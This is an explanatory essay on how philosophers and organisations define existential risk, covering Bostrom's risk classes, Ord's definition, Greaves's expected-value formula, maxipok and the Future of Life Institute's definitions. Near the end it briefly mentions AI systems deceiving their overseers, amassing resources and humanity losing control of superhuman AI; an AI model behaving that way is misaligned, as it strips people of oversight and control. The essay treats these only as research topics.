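# How research organisations define and categorise existential risk

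## What existential risk is and which organisations study it

An existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover. The clearest case is human extinction. Many researchers also include a permanent collapse of civilisation, and some include a future in which people survive but live permanently under very bad conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its present sense in a 2002 paper. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the subject, treats that paper as the start of a unified field. People who now use the term include philosophers, disaster researchers, grant-makers and campaigners. They do not all define it the same way, but they start from the idea of an irreversible disruption.

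### From disaster to existential catastrophe

Most disruptions, however, leave people outside the affected area who can send help. *Definition*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), describes a disaster as a "serious disruption" to the working of a community or society, with losses that may be more than it can cope with alone. A small disaster requires help from beyond the community, and a large one requires help from the rest of the country or from abroad.

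A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does severe harm across the world, so that there may be no unharmed region left to send help. Researchers have never agreed on how severe the harm has to be. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of what could kill everyone, gives two of the thresholds in use. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation uses a tenth of the world's population, which today is about 800 million people. The influenza of 1918 killed between 17 million and 100 million people, or 1 to 5 per cent of everyone alive, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. Humanity as a whole recovered from it quickly. In Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), a graph of world population over the last century barely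 shows the influenza or either of the world wars.

The next step on the scale is an existential catastrophe, from which humanity can never recover. A higher death toll alone does not make a catastrophe existential. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a model by Xia and colleagues in which a war between Russia and the United States kills more than five billion people, as smoke from burning cities dims the sun and harvests fail. (A rival model, by Reisner and colleagues, has less soot and a milder outcome.) Even on the grimmer estimate, about three billion people would survive. The war would be an existential catastrophe only if their descendants could never rebuild. If they did rebuild, it would still be the worst global catastrophe in history.

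Societies mostly learn about danger by trial and error. After something goes wrong, people investigate and make the next attempt safer. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, pointed out to the interviewer Andy Fitch that an existential catastrophe allows no next attempt. Researchers therefore have no past cases to count and have to reason from whatever indirect evidence they can find.

### Risk, hazard and vulnerability

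An existential risk is the chance that an existential catastrophe will happen, but even specialists sometimes confuse the two. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives an example from the biosecurity researchers Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assigned each pandemic arising from a certain kind of research a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, that makes little sense, because any global pandemic carries at least some small risk of extinction. They presumably meant that one in ten thousand such pandemics would end in extinction.

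An existential catastrophe can also be gradual. It occurs at the point of no return, which can come long before most of the harm. Convergence Analysis notes that Ord treats climate change this way. If people's actions this century made some later ruin unavoidable, Ord would place the existential catastrophe in this century, even though the worst suffering came later.

Two more terms, hazard and vulnerability, come from disaster research. A hazard is an event or process that could start a catastrophe, such as a war or a pathogen. A vulnerability is a weakness in a society that lets a hazard do great harm. Beard and Torres, drawing on the disaster-law scholars Liu, Lauta and Maas, give the example of a supervolcano. The eruption is the hazard. It throws particles into the upper atmosphere, less sunlight reaches the ground worldwide, and crops fail. The vulnerability is a food supply that depends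 on those crops. Disaster researchers call the link between the two, here the loss of sunlight, the exposure. Nobody can stop a supervolcano, so any protection would have to come from reducing the vulnerability, for instance by storing food.

The distinction also changes which events deserve attention. Liu, Lauta and Maas observe that when past civilisations collapsed, even small shocks could unsettle an already fragile society. A hazard too weak to threaten humanity by itself might therefore still set off an existential catastrophe.

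An existential risk factor is a condition that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. War between great powers is one of Ord's examples. Ord told Fitch that if people could rule out such a war for the coming century, perhaps a tenth of the total existential risk would disappear.

### Scope and severity

Bostrom describes the seriousness of a risk by its scope, severity and probability. Scope and severity form a grid. Scope has five levels: personal, local, global, trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all future generations, or nearly all). Severity has three levels: imperceptible (people barely notice the harm), endurable (the harm is significant but does not completely ruin anyone's quality of life) and crushing (the harm causes death or a drastic and permanent fall in quality of life).

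| Scope | Severity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Endurable | A stolen car |
| Local | Crushing | A genocide |
| Global | Crushing | A worldwide tyranny that does not last |
| Pan-generational | Imperceptible | The loss of one species of beetle |

Bostrom plots risks by scope and severity, and existential risks are those that are pan-generational in scope and crushing in severity. A temporary global tyranny does not qualify because, although its severity is crushing, later generations are free of it. The extinction of a beetle species is permanent, but it does not qualify either because it makes hardly anyone's life worse. Bostrom also includes the labels "cosmic" and "hellish" in brackets at the far ends of the two axes, for harms even wider in scope or more severe.

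The grid depends on a view about value. Bostrom assumes, for simplicity, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who gives less weight to people not yet born could accept every cell and still deny that the pan-generational row matters so much more than the global one.

### Three outcomes

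Three outcomes are often described as existential catastrophes, and *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) names all three. Extinction is a world without humans. Unrecoverable collapse is the loss of civilisation, with survivors who never rebuild it. In the version Ord described to Fitch, a ruined environment leaves people as foragers for good. Unrecoverable dystopia is a civilisation that survives in a very bad condition it can never leave, such as a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Ord treats all three as forms of lock-in, meaning a state of affairs that has become extremely hard to reverse.

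ÓhÉigeartaigh's review covers only scenarios that bear on extinction and excludes "more esoteric dystopian scenarios", which is reasonable for a paper about what could kill everyone. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves agrees that extinction is a useful concept but finds it too narrow as a definition of existential catastrophe, because analysts worry at least as much about other outcomes that would be similarly bad. The concept of permanent degradation is wider still and covers any lasting fall in the quality, freedom or agency of human life that does not end the species. It includes every unrecoverable dystopia, as well as milder permanent losses that few people would call dystopian.

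### Expected value

Many writers on existential risk compare such outcomes using expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a government can pay for only one of two rescue plans.

- Plan A certainly saves 1,000 people: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 lives.
- Plan B has a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000,000 people: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 lives.

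Plan B has ten times the expected value, although it will fail 99 times in 100.

The same arithmetic gives existential risk its enormous weight in Bostrom's work. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, that makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. A project that lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸, then has an expected value of 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶, or 100 million lives. Beard and Torres observe that one can instead take the size of this answer as a sign that something is wrong with the method.

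### The organisations

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 as a research group of philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, counts a 2008 conference and a book on global catastrophic risks among its main early achievements because they helped bring an academic field together. According to the closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

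The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is one of three centres within the University of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Its researchers work on biological, environmental and AI risks. According to its *About us* page, the philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees set it up in 2012. This followed a conversation that Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, traces to a taxi Price and Tallinn shared in Copenhagen in 2011.

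The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014 and is mainly a grant-maker and advocate. Its *Our mission* page lists policy work, public outreach, research grants and convening meetings, all directed at powerful technologies such as AI and nuclear weapons. In a note below its republished copy of Hebden's article, the institute also calls itself an AI think tank with more than 35 full-time staff.

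The Center for Humane Technology is an independent nonprofit for advocacy and public education. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, founded it in 2018 with the technologists Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. Its *About us* page describes how the center moved its focus from the harms of social media to those of AI. The center's best-known public education work is *The AI Dilemma*, a talk from March 2023 that has had 3.6 million views.

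Only some of these organisations are research bodies. The Cambridge centre is one and the Oxford institute was another. The Future of Life Institute funds a good deal of research by other people, while the Center for Humane Technology analyses the incentives of technology companies in order to change policy and public opinion. Funding still links the two kinds of organisation. The Future of Life Institute made one grant of $1 million to the Cambridge centre, according to its *University of Cambridge* grant notice, and earlier support from the same funder let the centre create a five-year post for its director. But the organisations' different purposes affect how to read what they write. A definition in an academic paper has to withstand objections from other academics, while a sentence on a campaigning organisation's website has to tell the public what the organisation is for, and may be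 vague about cases that a philosopher would want to settle.

### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres divide the history of the field up to 2020 into three waves of ideas and methods. Many scholars have moved between waves, and no wave replaced the one before. The first began with Bostrom's 2002 paper and mostly studied dangers one cause at a time. It combined a form of utilitarianism that seeks the greatest possible total wellbeing with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The second wave grew after 2009 out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It dropped the commitment to transhumanism and made expected value central. It also brought the field its largest inflow of money and a moral outlook called longtermism, which holds that the effects of present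 actions on the far future matter most because most people who will ever live will live then. The third wave came partly from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its researchers study how food, health, security and other systems fail together, pay more attention to vulnerability and exposure, and do not share a single moral theory. They are also looser with definitions. Some keep Bostrom's, while others refer to "human extinction", "civilisation collapse" or global catastrophic risk. Beard and Torres place themselves firmly in the third wave, which is relevant when weighing their criticisms of the other two.

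## Existential risk as the loss of humanity's potential

Bostrom, Ord and most later philosophers define an existential catastrophe by how much of humanity's potential it destroys, so an event can qualify even if nobody dies in it. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) explain why with a hypothetical example. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, and its surveillance makes rebellion impossible. After thousands of years, a supervolcano erupts, the ash prevents farming for decades, and no humans survive. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that the takeover did the worst of the damage, because the world the eruption ended had no prospect of getting better and would eventually have ended anyway.

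### The argument from the lost future

The argument for this wider class begins with why extinction would be bad. If everyone died tomorrow, some eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives. Bostrom thinks that most of the loss would be the destruction of the future. He draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone. Ord writes that humanity is about 200,000 years old, that the Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and that people who settled other worlds could have trillions of years. That leaves time for millions more generations, and perhaps for an end to disease and poverty.

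If extinction is so much worse than other disasters because of the future it destroys, then other events could be almost as bad for the same reason. A regime that nobody can ever overthrow might leave billions of people alive in every generation and still destroy nearly all the good those generations could have had. Someone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of the future has just as strong a reason to prevent that regime. A definition that excluded it because it involves no mass death would classify disasters by a feature that, on this view, accounts for only a small part of how bad they are.

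A critic who thinks extinction terrible mainly because of what it would do to people now alive can agree that a permanent tyranny would be dreadful and still see no reason to group the two together. The category that includes both therefore gets most of its importance from longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe roughly as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In *Summary*, a digest of a paper by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, Thornley discusses strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. He separates a version about the value of actions from a version about what people ought to do, so one could accept that protecting the far future does the most good and still deny that anyone has a duty to put it first.

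People who are not utilitarians can also have reasons to care about existential risk. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the building of juster societies and people's hopes for their grandchildren. An existential catastrophe would end or cripple that project. Bostrom also suggests that people may have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them, and that most of the world's population would, on reflection, favour reducing existential risk. None of these reasons involves multiplying tiny probabilities by 10¹⁶ lives, so someone who shares Adams's view could rank existential risk high among the world's problems without ranking it millions of times higher than the rest.

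### Bostrom's classes of 2002

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper measures potential largely by whether humanity reaches a good form of posthumanity, in which people or their successors have used technology to go far beyond present human limits. It divides existential risks into four classes.

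| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | A terrorist releases an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed and then kills |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | Civilisation falls after people have used up the coal and oil that were easy to reach, and nobody can rebuild it |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a form that realises very little of what was possible and desirable | A human mind copied onto a computer makes itself superintelligent and runs the world to suit itself |
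| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually, irrevocably loses the things people value | Colonists who spend everything on further colonisation outcompete everyone else and burn up the resources of space |

Bostrom ranked the possible bangs by a rough guess at their likelihood. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, in the form of bacteria-sized, self-replicating robots that eat the biosphere. Nuclear war came second, the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off came third, and a badly programmed superintelligence came fourth. Asteroids came near the bottom, and he left out supervolcanoes because they seemed too unlikely. Bostrom offered the order as a starting point for discussion. He thought a crunch was much less likely than a bang.

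Shrieks are harder to identify because, as Bostrom admits, doing so requires first deciding what is desirable. If a good posthuman world had to include as many as possible of the people alive today, a smooth and happy transition that took eighty years would be an existential catastrophe, since almost everyone now living would die before it was complete. Bostrom does not endorse that view, but the example shows how much a value judgement can change the list of threats.

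### Bostrom's classes of 2013

Bostrom's 2013 paper defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The paper's four new classes of risk depend on the concept of technological maturity, which means having close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature.

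*Human extinction* means that humanity dies out before reaching maturity, for instance after an asteroid impact. Bostrom includes every such case, even if some theories of value would judge it fairly benign.

*Permanent stagnation* means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Bostrom gives three ways this could happen:

- In an unrecovered collapse, civilisation falls and nobody rebuilds it. Bostrom expects that people would normally rebuild even after a global nuclear war, so a believable scenario has to include a reason why they could not. One candidate is a discovery that lets tiny groups destroy civilisation and that nobody can erase from human knowledge.
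- In plateauing, progress levels off somewhat above the present level, perhaps because a stable world government blocks new technology.
- In recurrent collapse, civilisation keeps falling and recovering. This needs a peculiar cause, strong enough to bring down the whole of civilisation, too weak to kill everyone, and able to strike again each time despite whatever the survivors have learned. The more cycles a scenario has, the likelier it is that one of them ends in extinction or in a breakthrough.

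*Flawed realisation* means that humanity reaches maturity but irreversibly wastes most of its potential. Machines without consciousness might replace people and build a rich, capable civilisation with nobody there to enjoy it. Or a mature civilisation might start well but be bound to decay because of how it began, for example by splitting into rival factions that can never reunite.

In *subsequent ruination*, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them, for example to hostile extraterrestrials. Bostrom includes it for completeness. People today can do little about it except help humanity reach maturity in good condition.

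The old and new classes match only roughly. Bangs correspond to extinction, crunches to stagnation and shrieks to flawed realisation, but whimpers are now divided between two classes. They fall under flawed realisation if the ruin was already built into the way humanity reached maturity, as in the wasteful race to colonise space, and under subsequent ruination if it was not, as in conquest by aliens.

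Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life in general, so the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by a worthy successor need not be a catastrophe. It might even be a catastrophe if such a change became permanently impossible. His scheme also counts plateauing as an existential catastrophe, even in a comfortable world with slightly better technology than ours. Critics have called the scheme techno-utopian for both reasons.

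### Ord's definition

Ord defines existential risks more briefly as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This definition needs no separate mention of extinction, because extinction destroys all of that potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity* explains that the word "humanity" does not exclude the value of other animals, the environment or whatever succeeds us. A new dark age, however terrible, does not qualify as an existential risk if people eventually recover from it.

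Ord sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, according to what becomes locked in. This division is easier to remember than Bostrom's and does not rely on the concept of technological maturity. But its dystopia category is broad, covering both Bostrom's machine civilisation without consciousness and a worldwide tyranny. A pleasant plateau fits less easily into that category, though Ord accepts that it could be an existential catastrophe. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord argues that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, merely locking in the present state would count. Ord compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the decision may ruin the rest of the child's life.

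Ord leaves vague how much potential must be lost, but adds that an event qualifies only if "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". A loss of 60 per cent would meet the first of these conditions but not the second, since a good deal would remain. Convergence Analysis would prefer the definition to specify "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, which is closer to the second, stricter condition. Ord also chose not to specify exactly how the set of possible futures determines potential. This doesn't matter for most purposes, since everyone agrees that extinction would destroy humanity's potential, but it does matter when a good future has become very unlikely without becoming impossible.

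### From potential to expected value

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Ord described a case that is a problem for Bostrom's definition, which requires a permanent loss. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, but there is a slight chance that humanity will escape. If the takeover does not count as an existential catastrophe, the definition omits the sort of event that people worried about the future should try to prevent. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent, as the definition requires it to be.

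To solve this, they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens, because it makes a good future so improbable, and it remains one even if humanity later escapes. They still recommend the term "extinction risk" wherever it is adequate, since everyone understands it.

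Greaves finds two faults in the definition most people would probably try first, that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. First, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down to a state in which nothing can live. Extinction that late would not be a catastrophe, so the definition needs the word "premature". Second, the definition treats the species as what matters. If people gradually evolved into a new species that was as intelligent and as capable of wellbeing, *Homo sapiens* would be gone without anyone necessarily losing anything.

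It also does not matter where intelligent life from Earth lives. Thriving settlements on other planets could make up for an uninhabitable Earth, though an unrelated alien civilisation flourishing elsewhere could not make up for the end of ours. With these changes, the definition becomes "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". It is still too narrow, because it leaves out a permanent global tyranny, as well as a change in climate that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support but does not bring extinction any closer.

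Greaves turns to definitions that count anything about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, as an existential catastrophe. These definitions assume that premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some people deny, for instance because of what humans do to other animals. Those people might still want a word for permanent tyranny, but they would need something other than extinction to compare it with, and Greaves leaves open what that should be.

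### Actual loss and expected loss

Loss could be measured by the value that an event actually destroys. Greaves thinks this a reasonable option, but it has awkward results. Shortly after a dictatorship took over the world, nobody could be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened, because the dictatorship might not last. Trivial acts would also sometimes count as existential catastrophes. Suppose you help a stranger across the road. The small delay affects which people later meet and which children they have, and a century later, one of the people born as a result becomes a permanent world dictator. Helping the stranger would then be an existential catastrophe, because it led to the loss of most of humanity's future.

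Using expected value excludes the road-crossing, because nobody could have expected it to do any harm. Counting only the harm contained in the event itself would also exclude the road-crossing, but Greaves points out that it would exclude extinction too, since most of what is bad about extinction is the absence of everything that would have come after it. Requiring that the loss be a predictable result of the event would be better, but once predictability matters, it is simpler to use expected value from the start.

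### The formula

Let V be the value of the future and E[V] its expected value. Let C be the event in question, and let X be the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

where α is a large fraction. The left side is the amount by which expected value falls if C happens. The bracket on the right is the amount by which it would fall if humanity died out at once. In words, C is an existential catastrophe if it costs more than a certain fraction of what extinction would cost. Greaves suggests that α could be 0.9, though 0.5 would also be reasonable, and is content to leave the choice open because the ordinary concept is vague in the same way.

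Measuring against X leaves out any value that does not depend on humanity, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet. It also removes the need to decide which possible future has a value of zero, since the formula uses only differences.

Expected value requires probabilities, and the answer can depend on which kind is used. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, meaning those that the available evidence supports. Bostrom reasoned similarly in 2002 about the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time feared might ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time because people did not yet know enough to rule it out. Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead mean objective probabilities. Greaves regards a version of that approach as a serious rival if it uses the kind of probabilities that historians and political scientists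 might use, such as President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. However, it is difficult to specify which science's probabilities are the right ones.

The words "given C" can also be interpreted in two ways. The usual method is conditioning, which means working out what one should expect on learning that C has happened. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which means working out what would follow if C happened, with the past held fixed. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a comet large enough to kill everyone is on its way, and let C be an announcement by astronomers that they have found it. Under conditioning, the announcement counts as an existential catastrophe, because anyone who learned of it should expect the comet to kill everyone. Under imaging, it is only evidence of a catastrophe, because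 it does not change the probability of a collision. Greaves's own example is of people who discover that the dictatorship they live under is permanent. She regards the result of conditioning as odd but not a serious problem, since it would not lead anyone to spend money in the wrong place.

### Three readings of "potential"

Most writers on existential risk still refer to potential, so Greaves asks what the word could mean in their definitions.

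If humanity's potential is the value of the best future that is still possible, no event would count as an existential catastrophe, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom of humanity back in place, so the best possible future would remain as good as ever. Greaves describes a less exotic problem case, a "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that people will overthrow it.

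To illustrate how the formula applies to this case, we can assume that the future is worth 100 before the takeover and 0 after extinction, and that α is 0.5. Under the regime, there is a 99 per cent chance of a future worth 2 and a 1 per cent chance of a future worth 100. By comparison, after a hypothetical war, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of recovering fully and a 10 per cent chance of never recovering, which would leave a future worth 0.

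| | Dictatorship | War |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value before | 100 | 100 |
| Expected value after | 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.98 | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 |
| Loss | 97.02 | 10 |
| Loss needed to qualify | more than 0.5 × (100 − 0) = 50 | more than 50 |
| Existential catastrophe? | Yes | No |

The dictatorship would easily qualify even if α were 0.9. But the best possible future is still worth 100, so on the first reading of "potential", humanity would have lost none of it.

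The war would be a grave existential risk, because it brings a one in ten chance that humanity never recovers. It would not be an existential catastrophe, although it might kill far more people than the takeover. With these values, it would count as an existential catastrophe only if the chance of never recovering were above one half.

Potential might instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity always took the best available course of action. Greaves rejects this definition because in many existential catastrophes humanity will predictably fail to take that course. People living under a permanent dictatorship, for example, could have a very good future if everyone, including the dictators, behaved as well as possible, so under this definition their potential would remain high.

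The remaining reading, which Greaves thinks is the right one, is that potential is simply expected value. On this reading, definitions based on potential and on expected value are equivalent, and it is less confusing to use the term "expected value" explicitly.

Greaves adds a requirement that the loss be permanent, because of an admittedly unrealistic case in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life is back to normal by 2200. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value could equal that of extinction. But the disasters that people worry about reduce the value of the whole future, and requiring permanence keeps the focus on those. The requirement also brings back some of the trouble that Cotton-Barratt and Ord had with Bostrom's definition, because it is hard to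 call a loss permanent if people do eventually escape from the catastrophe.

### Existential eucatastrophe

Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an escape an existential eucatastrophe, meaning an event after which there is much more expected value than before. Existential hope is the chance of such an event. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe", using the Greek prefix for "good", for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life on Earth was probably an existential eucatastrophe, since it may have made the planet's future far more valuable. If people overthrow the dictatorship in the example above, expected value rises from 2.98 back to 100, and one can say that an existential catastrophe took place and a eucatastrophe later cancelled it.

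Cotton-Barratt and Ord add that if the hope of escape disappears, humanity suffers a second existential catastrophe. This depends on how bad life is under the regime. With the numbers above, expected value would fall from 2.98 to 2, a loss of about a third, which is too small to count as an existential catastrophe when α is 0.5. If life under the regime were worth nothing, expected value would fall from 1 to 0, and the event would count. That second catastrophe would destroy only a hundredth as much value as immediate extinction would have destroyed before the takeover. Two existential catastrophes can differ greatly in size because the definition measures each loss as a fraction of the expected value remaining at the time.

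Existential risk and existential hope often describe the same situation. Suppose that humanity has a 30 per cent chance of a great success, and that the future is worth 100 if it succeeds and 10 if it fails. The expected value of the future is then 37. Success would be a eucatastrophe because it would raise that value by 63, and failure would be an existential catastrophe because it would lower it by 27, nearly three quarters of the total. Making success more likely therefore reduces the risk and increases the hope. Greaves notes that the two no longer coincide when success is already almost certain. If the chance of success were 99 per cent, success would raise the expected value by less than 1, but failure would still lower it by about 89.

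Cotton-Barratt and Ord see a practical difference between people who try to prevent particular threats and people who try to make the world robust against whatever comes. They associate existential hope with the second group. Greaves is not convinced, because if what comes is mostly danger, general preparation is just another way of reducing existential risk.

### Permanent losses below the threshold

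Any definition with a threshold excludes losses that fall just short of it. An event that permanently made the future 5 per cent worse would not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's, Ord's or Greaves's definition, yet on longtermist assumptions it would be an immense loss. How much this exclusion matters depends on how people use the category.

Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok for people acting for the good of humanity as a whole. They should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. This differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Bostrom observes that under maximin we ought to start partying, because some risk of extinction will remain whatever anyone does, and a follower of the rule would have to act as though extinction were certain.

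*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) challenges maxipok from within longtermism. In its main example, terrorists could soon use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone, and the chance that they will do so this century is 1 per cent. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every future time. Suppose the future is worth 100 if all goes well and 0 after extinction. Its expected value is then 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the world government and 1 × 95 = 95 with it. Under maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, because the only aim is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

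The paper separates the two effects with a formula. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript b marks the baseline, in which people do nothing useful with their time or money, and x marks the action being considered.

Overall impact = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The term before the plus sign is the gain from making an existential catastrophe less likely, here 0.01 × 100 = 1. The term after it is the effect on how good the surviving future is, here 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The total is −4, which equals 95 − 99.

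Maxipok would be sound if only two kinds of future were possible, very good and nearly worthless, because nobody could then make a future just 5 per cent worse. Bostrom has acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply in this way, and has suggested that many civilisations, once they are good enough, would move towards the best possible course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers the counterexample of an immortal dictator who learns what is morally right and does not care. It also considers the idea that value has an upper limit, which any decent future would come close to, but argues that even then there would be no limit to how bad a future could be, so terrible futures could still differ greatly in value.

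There is a more promising defence of the view that every future is either close to the best possible or close to worthless. The best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any ordinary use, which would make every other future look worthless by comparison. The paper leaves open whether this is true, but notes that different groups might control different parts of space and use them differently. If a third of the resources went to the best use and the rest to something worthless, the future would have a third of its possible value, which is close to neither extreme.

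A defender of maxipok can answer that extinction is permanent, while smaller changes fade over time. The paper replies that values, institutions and the distribution of power could all become locked in this century, especially if AI systems come to enforce them. The argument against maxipok is only as strong as this forecast. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle, so one case in which it fails does not refute it. But it would be a poor rule of thumb if choices like the one about world government turned out to be common.

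*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) makes the related argument that assumptions that began as rules of thumb have become fixed in the terminology and bias people against working out expected values. Convergence Analysis calls the losses that the threshold leaves out "non-existential trajectory changes", and adds that "non-existential" does not mean "not important".

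## The Future of Life Institute: extreme risks from powerful technologies

The Future of Life Institute uses different definitions of existential risk for the general public and for the AI researchers it funds. *Existential Risk*, a 2015 background page for the public, defines it as any risk that could eliminate all of humanity, or at least kill a large part of the world's population and leave the survivors unable to rebuild society "to current standards of living". *AI Existential Safety Research Definition*, which the institute uses for grants, is much closer to Bostrom's definition. It describes an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential" and gives extinction as an example.

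The institute's mission statement uses a looser phrase, "extreme large-scale risks". *Our Position on AI* (2024) divides the extreme risks of AI into societal risks such as political chaos, physical risks such as an AI-assisted biological attack, and existential risks such as losing control of superhuman systems. In this classification, existential risk is only one part of what the institute works on.

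### The case of a worldwide dictatorship

Suppose a permanent worldwide dictatorship kills few people on its way to power, and its subjects keep their homes, hospitals and incomes. This is not an existential catastrophe under the public definition, because nearly everyone survives and there is nothing to rebuild. It is one under the grant definition if the loss of freedom destroys enough of humanity's potential to count as drastic. The term "extreme large-scale risks" also covers this dictatorship, but it would cover one that fell after thirty years too.

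The three wordings also give different answers about disasters that do kill many people.

| Case | Public definition | Grant definition | "Extreme large-scale risks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent worldwide dictatorship takes power with few deaths | No | Yes | Yes |
| A war kills half of humanity, and the survivors stay free but never again live better than people did in 1970 | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
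| A pandemic kills a billion people, and the world then recovers fully | No | No | Yes |

Bostrom would probably count the war as an existential catastrophe, since he includes permanent stagnation, but someone who thinks life in 1970 was already fairly good might not call the loss drastic. The public definition is also odd because it compares the survivors with current living standards, so the richer the world is before a disaster, the more easily the survivors fall short.

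The institute worries about permanent dictatorship. In *Our Position on AI*, it warns that governments could use AI for surveillance and control, that a few companies could become more powerful than elected governments, and that either situation could quickly become irreversible. It has set up a programme of up to $5 million for projects that address such concentrations of power. But it calls this danger "catastrophic" and uses "existential" for superhuman AI, which it thinks could lead to "terminal disempowerment or literal extinction". Under the institute's own grant definition, permanent rule by a small group of people would be as much an existential risk as permanent rule by machines.

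The grant definition also separates research on existential safety from ordinary work on AI. It covers research on how to give AI systems objectives that do not reward deceiving their overseers or amassing resources. It excludes research on preventing self-driving cars from crashing, or on racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending, unless that research is part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk.

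### Four threats

In its podcast description, the Future of Life Institute names four risks: AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. It describes a different way each could cause harm.

Nuclear war would kill mainly through hunger. The Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear Weapons* cites a 1979 estimate that blast, radiation and failing power grids would kill between 28 and 88 per cent of Americans and between 22 and 50 per cent of Soviet citizens. The estimate predates the discovery of nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks the sun. According to climate models the institute cites, summers in several major farming regions would be 20°C colder for several years, and still about 10°C colder after ten years. Starvation, cold and epidemics would follow, even in a country that launched its whole arsenal and faced no retaliation. The institute stresses that such a war has nearly started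 by accident many times. Its background page says that nuclear winter could kill most people on Earth, which would meet the public definition only if the survivors could not rebuild.

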